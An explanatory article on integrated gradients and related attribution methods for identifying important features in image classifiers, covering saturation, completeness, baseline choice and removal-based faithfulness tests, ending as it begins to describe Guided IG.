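# Integrated gradients and the identification of important features in vision models

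## What does it mean for a feature to matter to a vision network?

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining a neural network's output. It compares one output, such as the score an image classifier gives a photograph for the label "St Bernard", with the score at a reference point such as a black image. It then divides the difference among the photograph's pixels or among features inside the network, giving each a positive or negative share. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced the method in 2017.

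People use integrated gradients to find out which features are important to a vision model. A simpler method, which takes less computation, is to treat the features most strongly active on a given image as the important ones. Whether integrated gradients improves on this depends first on what "important" means, and defining that requires some knowledge of what happens inside a classifier.

### From pixels to class scores

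An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and computes one score for each label. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes about 150,000 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The label with the highest score is the prediction. Classifiers for ImageNet, a photograph collection used in many experiments in this field, usually have 1,000 labels. The raw scores are called logits, and a final step can convert them into probabilities.

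A vision network has layers of neurons between the pixels and the scores. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before it, using weights set by training, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit), this function keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron's activation is the value it takes on a particular image. Without non-linear steps like ReLU, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum, and a pixel's contribution could be calculated by multiplying its value by its weight.

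In a convolutional network, each neuron takes input from a small window of the previous layer. The network reuses the same weights at every position, so one set of weights produces a grid of activations, called a channel. A channel for vertical edges has one neuron for each place where a vertical edge could be. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes how such detectors build on each other in that network. The first layer consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which respond to edge-like stripes. A circle detector in a later layer draws on earlier curve detectors. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports neurons in still higher layers for buttons, patches of cloth and buildings.

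A vision transformer treats an image as a sequence of square patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that such a network can classify images very well without a convolutional backbone. An image of height *h* and width *w*, cut into patches of side *p*, gives *hw/p²* patches (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). A 224-pixel square image with 16-pixel patches therefore gives 196 patches, each a list of 768 numbers. The network adds one extra vector, the class token, and passes the whole sequence through layers of self-attention, an operation that lets every position take in information from every other. It then predicts the label from the class token's final vector alone.

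Single neurons are awkward to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated patterns. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get around this. An SAE is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first, and it rewrites an activation vector *x* as

*x* = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *b* + *ε*

Each *v* is a fixed direction from a large dictionary, each *a*, called a latent, is the amount of that direction in *x*, *b* is a constant, and *ε* is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. The SAE is trained to reconstruct *x* accurately with few active latents. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 30,000 latents on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and allowed only 64 latents to be active at a time. Researchers hope that this sparsity makes each latent stand for one recognisable thing, such as blue plumage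 or sand.

"Feature" here means anything that can have an importance score, whether a pixel, a neuron, a channel or a latent.

### Response, activation and dependence

In a photograph of a St Bernard on a lawn, a feature that responds to grass will be strongly active simply because there is a lot of grass. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, use this example to warn that grass may be important for describing the network's activations on the picture without being crucial for the label.

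Suppose the grass feature has an activation of 8 and each unit adds 0.1 to the St Bernard score, while a feature for drooping jowls has an activation of 2 and each unit adds 3. The grass feature is four times as active, but it contributes 0.8 to the score, while the jowl feature contributes 6.

People often confuse three questions about a feature: what it responds to, how active it is on a given image, and how much the network's output depends on it.

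Identifying what a feature responds to means looking at its behaviour over many images. Researchers usually collect the images that activate it most, or generate artificial ones, a technique that *Feature Visualization* (2017) made popular. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) uses network dissection, which compares each unit's activity with a range of human concepts such as object classes. However, *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) shows that a neuron's activation can also rise because something is absent. For example, a classifier may treat the lack of another breed's snout as evidence for "Irish setter". *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) found that classification in DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images alone, draws on latents that are active everywhere except on the target object.

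A feature can be active in one part of an image because of something in another part, since self-attention moves information around the image. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a CLIP latent for despair that was most active on a patch of background floor because of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. When they inspected 100 latents in each layer by hand, such mismatches were rare in early layers and reached about 14% in layer 22.

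A feature's activation on a given image can be read off directly, but it need not reflect the feature's effect on later layers. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) point out that ReLU activations are never negative but contributions can be, so a highly active unit may be lowering the output.

Dependence is the only one of the three that requires a choice of output. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) calls this choice the quantity of interest. It might be the score for "sports car", or that score minus the score for "convertible". In the paper's example, the most influential channel for the difference picked out the car's hard top, which one would expect to separate the two classes. Wheels and doors also matter for "sports car", but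 they do not help to distinguish it from a convertible.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) measured how selective each unit was for one class and how much switching the unit off harmed the network's performance. Selectivity was a poor guide to the harm, and in networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the correlation was negative (−0.43). That seemed to undermine the practice of studying selective units. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) responded by measuring the effect on each class separately. Switching off a single unit barely changed accuracy averaged over all classes, as the earlier work had found, but it often did serious harm to a few of them. For example, without a unit selective for beds, the network became much worse at classifying bed-related scenes. The two findings are compatible because a unit can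 matter a great deal for one output and hardly at all for the average. It therefore makes little sense to call a unit important without saying which output it is important for.

### Why people rank by activation

Activations take very little compute, since one forward pass from pixels to scores produces all of them. The user does not have to pick an output, so the same ranking can serve for classification, segmentation or browsing. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual practice. The user highlights some patches, the software adds up each latent's activations over those patches, and the latents with the largest totals become the candidates for study.

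Activation is a reasonable starting point, because a latent at zero adds nothing to the reconstruction, and this rules out nearly the whole dictionary. Ranking the remaining latents by activation is harder to justify. In *Beyond Input Activations*, a paper on language models, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that this assumes an unproven link between activation and causal influence.

The alternative is to use the gradient. The gradient of an output *y* with respect to a feature *a*, written ∂*y*/∂*a*, is the rate at which *y* changes when *a* changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays fixed. In the example above, the gradients were 0.1 for grass and 3 for jowls. A single backward pass through the network, the procedure used in training, gives the gradient of one output with respect to every feature. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied this to pixels and drew the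 result as a saliency map. The bright pixels in such a map are those where a small change would most change the prediction, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains.

A gradient alone is not yet a contribution, because it leaves out how much of the feature is there. A picture with no dog in it could still have a large gradient for jowls. Attribution combines the two into a signed score for how much a feature contributed to a chosen output. Dreyer and colleagues define the attribution of a latent as the change in output when its activation goes to zero, and approximate this by

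*y* − *y*(with *a* = 0) ≈ *a* × ∂*y*/∂*a*

Activation is one of the two factors in the formula, so if every feature had the same gradient, ranking features by the formula would give the same order as ranking them by activation. Dreyer and colleagues accordingly treat activation as an "output-agnostic proxy" for relevance. How good a proxy it is depends on how much the gradients differ, which has to be determined by experiment.

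The approximation can be inaccurate because it takes the gradient only at the actual image and assumes that the output would keep changing at that rate as the feature's value falls to zero. In a non-linear network, the rate may change along the way. Integrated gradients addresses this by adding up gradients along a path from a reference point, or baseline, to the actual values.

### Checking the scores by removing features

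Attribution scores are estimates and need to be checked, most naturally by ablation. This means removing the feature, usually by setting it to zero, and running the network again to see how the output changes. To test an SAE latent, Stevens and colleagues encode an activation vector into latents, record the reconstruction error, change the latent, decode, and add the error back, so that the edit is the only difference from the original. When they suppressed a "blue feathers" latent on a picture of a blue jay, CLIP's prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. When they suppressed a "sand" latent in DINOv2, the labels for the beach patches changed to "earth, ground" or "water", and those for the rest of the scene stayed much the same. These examples are hand-picked, but they show that ablation can provide evidence that looking at activations cannot.

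Ablating every feature instead of using attribution would take a lot of compute, because each feature needs its own forward pass and the SAEs of Stevens and colleagues have 24,576 latents. Ablating single units can also mislead, and *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) gives redundancy as one reason. If two channels carry the same information, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless.

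Faithfulness is the agreement between importance scores and the measured effects of changing the features. The two most popular tests of it remove or add features cumulatively, which also helps somewhat with redundancy. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) named them the deletion and insertion tests in *RISE*. The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance, highest first, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. If the scores are good, the curve drops sharply, so a small area under it is better. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first, so a large area is better. Both tests can also be applied to hidden features. Fel and colleagues delete a concept by setting its coordinate to zero, and begin insertion with a vector of zeros.

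Before these tests, researchers mostly compared importance maps with boxes that people had drawn around objects. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that this rewards agreement with humans rather than accuracy about the network. For example, a classifier might use grass to detect cows, but the comparison would favor a map that highlighted the cow over one that correctly highlighted the grass. Removal tests avoid this problem because they score a map by how the network's output changes when pixels are removed.

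### Images the network never met

Removal tests are also hard to interpret, because a photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training set. The score could fall because the missing pixels mattered or because the network behaves erratically on strange images.

Petsiuk and colleagues noted from the start that an oval region pasted onto a plain grey canvas may be classified as a balloon. They therefore started from a blurred image for insertion, but kept constant values for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) shows that the distortion can be systematic in medical images, where masking unimportant parts of a scan can push predictions towards "healthy" even when the tumour is still visible. *On the notion of missingness for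 path attribution explainability methods* (2025) avoids ablation tests for its medical classifier, partly because nobody knows which replacement values would be neutral.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and over 2,000 ImageNet images. They changed only what replaced the removed pixels, such as noise, a constant or a local average, and the ranking of the methods changed with it. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but this was because about 80% of the score built up while the images were still far from natural, so the score mostly depended on how quickly a method got the network past that stage. None of the existing replacements they tried both removed the information and kept the images realistic. They propose a new one, computed separately for each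 model, that improves the trade-off.

The difficulty already appears in a linear model, so it does not come from the complexity of deep networks. Let the output be a sum of terms *wᵢxᵢ*. Replacing pixel *i* with zero changes the output by *wᵢxᵢ*, so the best possible ranking is by gradient times input, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores. If we instead add random noise to the pixel, the average change depends on *wᵢ* alone, and Picard and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is then optimal. Both tests are called deletion, but a different method is best under each.

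We should be careful about comparisons where integrated gradients does well on deletion tests. If its baseline is a black image and the test replaces deleted pixels with black, then black represents missing information in both, which puts methods that define importance differently at a disadvantage.

The problem is probably milder for SAE latents, at least when only a few are switched off. Zero is an unusual value for a pixel in a photograph of a lawn, but it is normal for a latent when only 64 out of 30,000 are active, so switching off one or two active latents leaves a fairly ordinary vector. The vector becomes unusual once most of them are off, and the insertion test starts with all latents at zero, a state that real photographs do not produce.

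## How does integrated gradients compute an attribution?

The gradient at the actual image can be zero even for a feature the output depends on heavily. This is called saturation, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed integrated gradients to deal with it.

### When the gradient is zero

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

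*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)

Suppose a function's output equals *x* until *x* reaches 1, then stays at 1. The output is 1 at the input, *x* = 2, and 0 at the baseline, *x* = 0. Since only *x* differs between the two, it must be responsible for the whole difference. But the function is flat at *x* = 2, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0.

Integrated gradients uses the average gradient between 0 and 2 instead. The gradient is 1 on the first half of that interval and 0 on the rest, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in *x*, which is 2, gives an attribution of 1.

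Saturation can also make gradient times input rank features in the wrong order. Suppose the output is *f*(*x*₁) + 0.1*x*₂ and both inputs are 2. Gradient times input gives 0 for *x*₁ and 0.2 for *x*₂, while integrated gradients gives 1 and 0.2. Setting *x*₁ to zero would lower the output by 1, and setting *x*₂ to zero would lower it by 0.2, so integrated gradients ranks the two inputs correctly here.

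*Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which introduced a rival attribution method called DeepLIFT, had already warned that saliency maps can mislead when the local gradient is zero. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, an earlier account of integrated gradients, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) checked how common saturation is in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), a convolutional network. They multiplied the pixel values of 30 random ImageNet photographs by a factor α, from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). The probability of the predicted label levelled off in every case, and for most photographs it did so around α = 0.2. The logits levelled off too, so the conversion to probabilities cannot fully explain the saturation.

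GoogLeNet labels one photograph in the paper "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.994. Most of the pixels with large gradients are above or to the left of the camera. When the researchers blacked out parts of those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.997, so the prediction did not require them. In darker versions of the photograph, the gradients were much larger, and the largest were on the camera itself. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the gradients of important features become small only once the network has learned those features well, in which case we should expect saturation in good classifiers.

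### The formula and why the scores add up

Let *F* be the chosen output, *x* the input and *x*′ the baseline. The integrated gradients attribution of feature *i* is

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

The point *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′) lies a fraction α of the way along the straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the input *x*. ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ is the gradient of the output with respect to feature *i* at that point, and integrating it from α = 0 to α = 1 gives its average over the line. The factor *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ is the feature's change from baseline to input. The attribution is therefore this change multiplied by the average gradient, and it is negative if the change tends to lower the output.

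Integrated gradients changes all the features together, from their baseline values to their values in the input. With a black baseline, the halfway point is the whole photograph at half brightness, so the method computes the gradient for a pixel on a dog's nose with the rest of the dog darkened too.

Completeness means that the attributions sum to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′). To prove it, write the output along the line as a function of α alone:

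*g*(α) = *F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))

Then *g*(0) is the output at the baseline and *g*(1) is the output at the input. Each feature moves at the constant rate *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ as α increases, so by the chain rule

*g*′(α) = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ

with the gradients taken at the point that α picks out. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of a rate of change is the total change. Hence

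*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′) = ∫₀¹ *g*′(α) dα = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ dα = Σᵢ IGᵢ(*x*)

The gradient of a ReLU network is not defined everywhere, because a ReLU has a kink at zero and no derivative there. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that completeness holds as long as *F* is continuous and has derivatives almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that these conditions are not enough. For example, max(*x*₁, *x*₂) has no partial derivatives where *x*₁ = *x*₂, so if the path runs along that line, there is no gradient to integrate. They prove completeness if the output of *F* never changes by more than some fixed multiple of the change in the input, and *F* is differentiable at almost every point on the path. Common deep networks meet the first condition. A ReLU network would violate the second only if a stretch of the path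 ran exactly along a kink, which is unlikely with real photographs.

For most image classifiers, the score of a black image is close to zero, so the attributions divide up nearly the whole output. Completeness fixes only their sum, which would stay the same if 0.3 were moved from one pixel's attribution to another's, so arguing for this particular division requires further axioms.

### A worked example

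Let *F* = *x*₁*x*₂², with input (1, 2) and baseline (0, 0). The output is 4 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

The gradients are ∂*F*/∂*x*₁ = *x*₂² and ∂*F*/∂*x*₂ = 2*x*₁*x*₂. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 2), the point at fraction α is (α, 2α), where both gradients equal 4α². The integral of 4α² from 0 to 1 is 4/3. Multiplying this by the change in each input, 1 for *x*₁ and 2 for *x*₂, gives attributions of 4/3 and 8/3. They sum to 4, which is the change in *F* between the two endpoints.

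A computer usually cannot solve the integral exactly, so it averages the gradient at several points. At the midpoints of four equal intervals (α = 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8), the values of 4α² are 0.0625, 0.5625, 1.5625 and 3.0625, which average 1.3125.

| Method | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, exact | 4/3 | 8/3 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, four midpoints | 1.3125 | 2.625 | 3.9375 |
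| Gradient times input | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Setting one feature to zero | 4 | 4 | 8 |

In this example, gradient times input gives three times the correct total because both gradients are largest at the input, whereas under saturation a single gradient is too small. Both methods rank the features the same way, so gradient times input would be enough for someone who only wanted to know which feature matters more.

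Ablation gives a different result from both. Setting either feature to zero makes the product zero, so each feature looks responsible for the entire output. Sundararajan and colleagues (2016) call this a common pitfall of ablation-based scores, which can be too large or too small depending on how features interact. One could equally say that integrated gradients fails to predict the ablations here. This matters for tests of faithfulness because a correctly computed attribution can still differ from the effect of removing the feature.

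The midpoint scores add up to 0.0625 less than 4, entirely because of the approximation. Completeness therefore gives a practical way to check the approximation, which is to compare the sum of the scores with the change in output and use more points if the gap is too large. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5%. A small gap doesn't guarantee that each score is accurate, because errors in different features can cancel.

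The position of the points also matters. The formula in the 2017 paper uses the end of each interval, which in this example would give a sum of 5.625 with four steps. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, lists 50 steps and a scheme called Gauss–Legendre quadrature as the defaults. This scheme chooses the points and their weights so that *m* points give the exact integral of any polynomial of degree up to 2*m* − 1. Two points would be enough for our example. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to remove the approximation error in networks for graph data that are built entirely from polynomials. Ordinary image classifiers contain ReLUs and other operations that are not polynomials, so the error remains.

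### The same sum in economics

Economists used this calculation, which they call Aumann–Shapley pricing, to divide a joint cost among several goods or customers long before researchers applied it to neural networks. Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984) explain it roughly this way in *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*. Production grows from nothing to its final level, with all the goods in fixed proportions. At each moment, each good is charged the cost of producing a little more of it. The average charge per unit is the good's price. If we replace quantities with pixel values and the cost with a class score, the total charge to each good becomes a pixel's integrated gradients attribution with a black baseline.

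According to the survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988), Billera, Heath and Raanan were the first to apply these prices, in 1978. They worked out telephone rates for Cornell University that would share the cost of the service among its users.

Gradient times input also corresponds to a pricing rule in economics, which charges every unit the cost of the last one. The revenue from this rule generally doesn't equal the total cost. In an example from Samet and colleagues, with two depots supplying two destinations, such prices would bring in 40,100 against a cost of 20,300.

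Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, applied the idea to changes between any two points. In their example, a firm's spending on an imported good is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. Multiplying each change by the gradient at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, a total of 130.5. Integrating the gradient along the straight line from the initial to the final values gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which sum to 86.

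The analogy between costs and networks is imperfect. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that economists assume extra demand never lowers the total cost, so nobody's share is negative. In a network, however, a brighter pixel can easily lower a class score. The formula still works, but proofs that it is the only acceptable one do not automatically apply to networks.

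### Running it on a photograph

A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, applies the method to GoogLeNet and a photograph of a fireboat spraying water. The procedure is:

1. Choose an output and a baseline. The tutorial uses the probability of "fireboat" and a black image.
2. Create images at equal steps between the baseline and the photograph. Fifty steps give 51 images, including the two ends.
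3. Run the network on each image and compute the gradient of the output with respect to all 150,528 colour values.
4. Average the gradients over the images, separately for each colour value.
5. Multiply each average by the difference between the photograph and the baseline.
6. Add up the red, green and blue scores of each pixel to get a single map.

Integrated gradients takes about 50 times as much computation as a single gradient, but still far less than removing the pixels one by one.

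In the tutorial's example, the probability of "fireboat" levels off at about 40% when α reaches around 0.6. The resulting map highlights the water cannons and jets of water more than the boat, so the network might have trouble recognizing a fireboat that is not spraying.

In step 5, any pixel as black as the baseline scores zero, which is one reason the choice of baseline matters. In step 6, the tutorial adds absolute values, so a pixel with +0.02 for red and −0.02 for blue scores 0.04 instead of 0. The resulting map shows where the attributions are large but not their direction, and the pixel scores do not add up to the change in output. Keeping the signs seems better for ranking pixels by their contribution to the label.

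The choice in step 1 between a logit and a probability is less obvious. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the gradient of a label's probability *p* contains the gradient of its logit multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), along with terms for the other labels. For the reflex camera, *p* = 0.994, so *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.006. The probability of a confident prediction can therefore have a tiny gradient even if the logit still changes with the pixels.

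The output being explained can also be an incorrect label or an activation inside the network. In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues examined a photograph of a cricket that GoogLeNet had labelled as a mantis. The attribution maps for "cricket" and "mantis" were similar, and the "mantis" map emphasised the cricket, so they suspected a fault in how the network recognises mantises. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) uses the same formula, with a black baseline and 50 to 300 steps, to trace a concept's activation in a vision model back to pixels.

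### What the flat part of the path contributes

Miglani and colleagues found that most of the attribution in three convolutional networks came from the part of the path where the output had nearly stopped rising. They used 2,500 ImageNet images, with logits as the output. They split each path at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its rise, computed attributions for the two parts separately, and compared the sums of their absolute values. In Inception-v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, the split came at α = 0.28 on average, and the attributions from the flat remainder were about 2.5 times as large as those from the rise. In ResNet-50 and VGG-19, they were about 1.8 times as large.

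This is compatible with completeness, which applies to any section of the line. The attributions from the flat part must sum to the last 10% of the rise, but they can include large positive and negative scores that nearly cancel. For example, scores of +5 for one pixel and −5 for another add up to no change in the output. The gradient with respect to each pixel therefore need not be close to zero where the output is flat, although it was in the example with one ReLU.

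These large scores appear to be mostly noise. Miglani and colleagues set pixels to zero, once starting with the highest scores and once with the lowest, and measured the area between the two curves. A larger area is better. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 with the rising part alone, 0.249 with standard integrated gradients and 0.157 with the flat part alone. The order was the same for the other two networks. Integrating along a path captures informative gradients that a single gradient at the input would miss, but it also includes a long stretch of less informative ones.

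### The original evidence on images

Sundararajan and colleagues supported their case for using integrated gradients on images mainly with visual examples. Their 2017 paper shows its maps for several photographs next to maps from gradient times input, and they judged that integrated gradients better showed each image's distinctive features. They also applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. In the example they show, the attributions were concentrated on a few spots that looked like lesions, and were positive around the edges of the spots and negative inside.

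The 2016 paper reports two small quantitative tests on GoogLeNet. In one, the researchers blacked out the 5,000 pixels with the highest attributions, about 10% of the image, in batches of 100. Averaged over 150 images, the model's score fell further when they ranked pixels by integrated gradients than when they used plain gradients. In the other, they measured the share of attribution inside boxes people had drawn around the objects. This share was larger for integrated gradients than for plain gradients on 82 of 100 images, and the average difference was 8.4 percentage points. They had selected images where the box covered less than two thirds of the picture and removing its contents greatly reduced the score.

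Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that the first test relies on unnatural images and that the second counts relevant surroundings, like the leaf under a cabbage butterfly, as mistakes. They also spent a lot of time "eyeballing" maps, which they called a "subjective process prone to interpretation and cherry-picking". In 2017 they wrote that they could think of no empirical test that would separate the faults of an attribution method from those of the network or the altered images, so they turned to axioms.

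The 2016 comparison also has a problem because the plain gradient maps used only the size of the gradient, whereas integrated gradients also multiplies by the pixel's value. Blacking out a bright pixel changes the image more than blacking out a dark one, so this multiplication could explain some of the advantage in the removal test even if averaging gradients along the path contributed nothing. A comparison with gradient times input would have separated the two effects, but for images the original papers make that comparison only by eye.

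## How much do the baseline, the path and the number of steps change the result?

Integrated gradients requires the user to choose a baseline, a path and a number of steps. The baseline and path affect what the scores mean, while the number of steps affects only how accurately they are calculated.

Changing the baseline can reverse the ranking of the inputs. For the function *F* = *x*₁*x*₂² at the input (1, 2), the baseline (0, 0) gave attributions of 4/3 and 8/3, so *x*₂ ranked first. If we move the baseline to (0, 1), the output there is still 0, so the attributions still have to sum to 4. The point at fraction α of the new path is (α, 1 + α), where the gradients are (1 + α)² and 2α(1 + α). These average 7/3 and 5/3 over the path. Both inputs change by 1, so the attributions equal these averages, and *x*₁ now ranks first.

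Both calculations are correct. The second takes 1 as the normal value of *x*₂, so *x*₂ gets credit only for its rise from 1 to 2.

### Black pixels and other blind spots

With a black baseline, a black pixel doesn't change along the path, so its attribution is zero no matter how much the network relies on it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, where the attribution map leaves out the black parts of the animal. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) shows the same problem with black jets.

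Giving no attribution to features that match the baseline is partly intended, since the baseline stands for absence and an absent feature should get no credit. But in a picture of a killer whale, black pixels can be part of the animal. In a medical example from Sturmfels and colleagues, a patient's blood sugar and the baseline are both 0, so blood sugar gets no attribution for a prediction of high risk, even though that level would be fatal.

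A white baseline only moves the blind spot to white pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues examine four alternatives to a single colour:

- The maximum distance baseline sets every colour value to the allowed value farthest from the one in the photograph. No pixel matches it, but it looks like a crude negative of the photograph and so contains a lot of information about it.
- A blurred copy of the photograph removes fine detail. Pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change, so this baseline favours edges and texture over even surfaces.
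- Uniform noise gives every pixel a random colour. Some pixels match the photograph by chance and get scores near zero.
- Gaussian noise adds random amounts to the photograph's own values, and has the same problem with chance matches.

Averaging over many random baselines mostly removes the chance matches. Expected gradients, a method from Erion and colleagues, does this with training images as the baselines:

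EGᵢ(*x*) = E[(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ]

E stands for the average over random draws of a training image *x*′ and a fraction α between 0 and 1. Each draw needs one gradient, so 500 draws take about as much computation as integrated gradients with 500 steps. The attributions sum to the output for the photograph minus the average output for the training images. Black pixels can now get substantial scores, because most training images have a lighter pixel in the same place.

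The scores now explain why this photograph gets a higher "killer whale" score than a typical photograph, which is often closer to what people want to know. However, the images along each path are blends of two unrelated photographs, and the network didn't train on those either.

Sturmfels and colleagues tested these baselines on 1,000 photographs that Inception-v4, a convolutional network, had classified correctly. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with average or blurred values and tracked the logit. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also used blurring, but deletion results are hard to trust when the method and the test match in this way. In a second test, they removed a box around the centre of each map, and all the baselines did about equally well, only slightly better than random maps.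 Sturmfels and colleagues didn't name a best baseline.

The best choice also seems to depend on the type of image. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, measured how well attribution maps matched regions that people had marked, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They ran standard integrated gradients with three baselines:

| Baseline | ImageNet photographs | Retina photographs |
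|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Average over black and white | 0.667 | 0.824 |
| Average over two random images | 0.689 | 0.791 |

The ranking of baselines by agreement with people on the retina photographs is the reverse of the ranking on ImageNet. Agreement with people isn't the same as faithfulness to the network, so these rankings don't show which baseline is right. But the reversal is a reason not to assume that a default baseline for one kind of image will suit another.

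Another approach defines absence by the network's prediction. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, argues that an uninformative baseline should leave the network as uncertain as possible between the labels. A black image may not do this, because an image that looks empty to a person can still make some labels much more probable than others.

### Baselines for hidden features

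For a channel after a ReLU or a latent of a sparse autoencoder, zero is the obvious baseline because it means that the feature is inactive. It has the same problem as a black baseline, since an inactive feature always gets zero attribution. For example, in the classifier that treats the lack of another breed's snout as evidence for "Irish setter", a latent for that snout would be 0 on a picture of a setter. It would therefore get zero attribution, even though its absence is evidence for the class.

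The main alternative baseline is the feature's mean over a dataset. If the snout latent averages 2 but is inactive in this image, and each unit of it lowers the setter score by 0.5, its attribution is (0 − 2) × (−0.5) = 1. The mean baseline can therefore attribute part of the score to a feature's absence, but it may give small scores to thousands of inactive latents, which makes the list of candidates much longer. If a latent is nearly always off, its mean may also be a value it rarely takes.

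Neither baseline is fully consistent from layer to layer. Suppose a neuron *b* = ReLU(*a* + 1) takes its input from a neuron *a* in the layer before, and the output is 3*b*. On some image *a* = 2, so *b* = 3 and the output is 9. If we set *b* to zero, the output falls to 0, so *b* has an attribution of 9. If we set *a* to zero, the output falls only to 3, because the constant inside the ReLU keeps *b* at 1, so *a* has an attribution of 6.

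The mean has a similar problem. Let *b* = ReLU(*a*), with *a* equal to −1 on half of the images and 1 on the other half. The mean of *a* is 0, which would make *b* equal to 0, but the mean of *b* is 0.5. On an image where *a* = 1, *b* has risen by 1 according to the first layer's baseline but by 0.5 according to the second layer's.

We could avoid the inconsistency by running one reference image through the network and using the activations it produces as the baseline in each layer. The total to be explained would then be the same for every layer. But we would have to choose the reference image, and any activation that matched its baseline value would get zero attribution, just as black pixels do with a black baseline image.

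For a single layer, a zero baseline seems a reasonable default for finding which active features support a prediction, and a mean baseline if the absence of features matters too. If the top features differ between the two baselines, a report of the results should include both rankings.

### Where the noise comes from

Integrated gradients maps of photographs often have speckles of high attribution on irrelevant background. Miglani and colleagues traced much of this noise to the part of the path where the output is nearly flat. Kapishnikov and colleagues explain how pixels can accumulate large attributions in that part.

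The gradient describes how the output would respond to a change in any direction, but the path goes in only one. Take *F* = 100(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The output is 0 along the whole path, but *x*₁ gets an attribution of 100 and *x*₂ gets −100. These scores are fine if the network really compares the two pixels. However, an image classifier also has large gradients in the many directions where tiny changes to irrelevant pixels would alter its prediction. For one photograph in the paper, the output hardly changed after α = 0.3, but the gradients remained large.

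Kapishnikov and colleagues found that the gradients at different steps were correlated, so attribution kept building up on the same irrelevant pixels. If the gradients were unrelated, the noise would mostly average out.

### Guided integrated gradients

Guided IG, the method that Kapishnikov and colleagues propose, keeps the two ends of the path but changes the order in which pixels move between them:

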